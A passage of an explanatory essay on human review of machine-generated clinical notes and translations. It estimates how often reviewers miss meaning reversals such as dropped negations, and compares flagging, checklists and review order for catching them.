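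The objection is right that giving every reversal 25 points makes the total too high. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of unsupported sentences as major. If the same share of reversals did 25 points of harm and the rest did 1, the average would be 11.6 points, and the harm ratio after review would be about 16 instead of 35. The notes they studied also had 286 major omissions, compared with 84 major unsupported sentences of all types, so a review process that looked only for reversals would miss most of the serious errors.

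But the form of an error helps predict whether a reviewer will notice it, whatever the sentence is about. It therefore makes sense to base the miss rate on the error's form and the harm on its consequence. Reviewers would record both for each error, for example "reversal, could change treatment" or "reversal, no practical effect", and each combination would get its own line in the formula.

In practice, flagging every negation could give reviewers too many false alarms. If 2,500 of 10,000 sentences contain a negation and all 43 inversions are among them, fewer than 2% of the flags would mark an inversion. Reviewers might then ignore the flags, as some of the professional translators ignored highlights.

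This is a good argument against showing each negation as a warning. A checklist is different because listing an item doesn't imply that it is wrong, although people may still start to tick boxes without looking. Organisations can shorten the list by including only the parts of a document that tell someone what to do, such as the plan in a clinical note. Software can shorten it further by flagging only sentences in which the source and the output seem to differ, though this also produces false alarms, as it did with the farm machinery manuals.

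Some fluency errors may also be useful because they show readers that a text needs checking. If reviewers fix them first, a reversed sentence will look more trustworthy. The reading experiments give some support for this, since adding obvious grammatical errors raised the rejection rate for harder ones from about 22% to 36%.

In the example, leaving all 200 fluency errors in the text, instead of fixing 90% of them, would add 180 points of harm. To make up for that, reviewers would have to find 52% of the inversions instead of 35%, a rise of 17 percentage points. The rise in the reading experiment was about 14 percentage points, and it concerned grammar, not reversed meanings. But if each inversion counted as 100 points of harm, a rise of just over 4 percentage points would be enough.

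Reviewers can attend to both meaning and language by checking the meaning against the source while the text is still rough, then correcting the language. Whoever corrects the language should also have the source, since even a small style edit can remove a "not".
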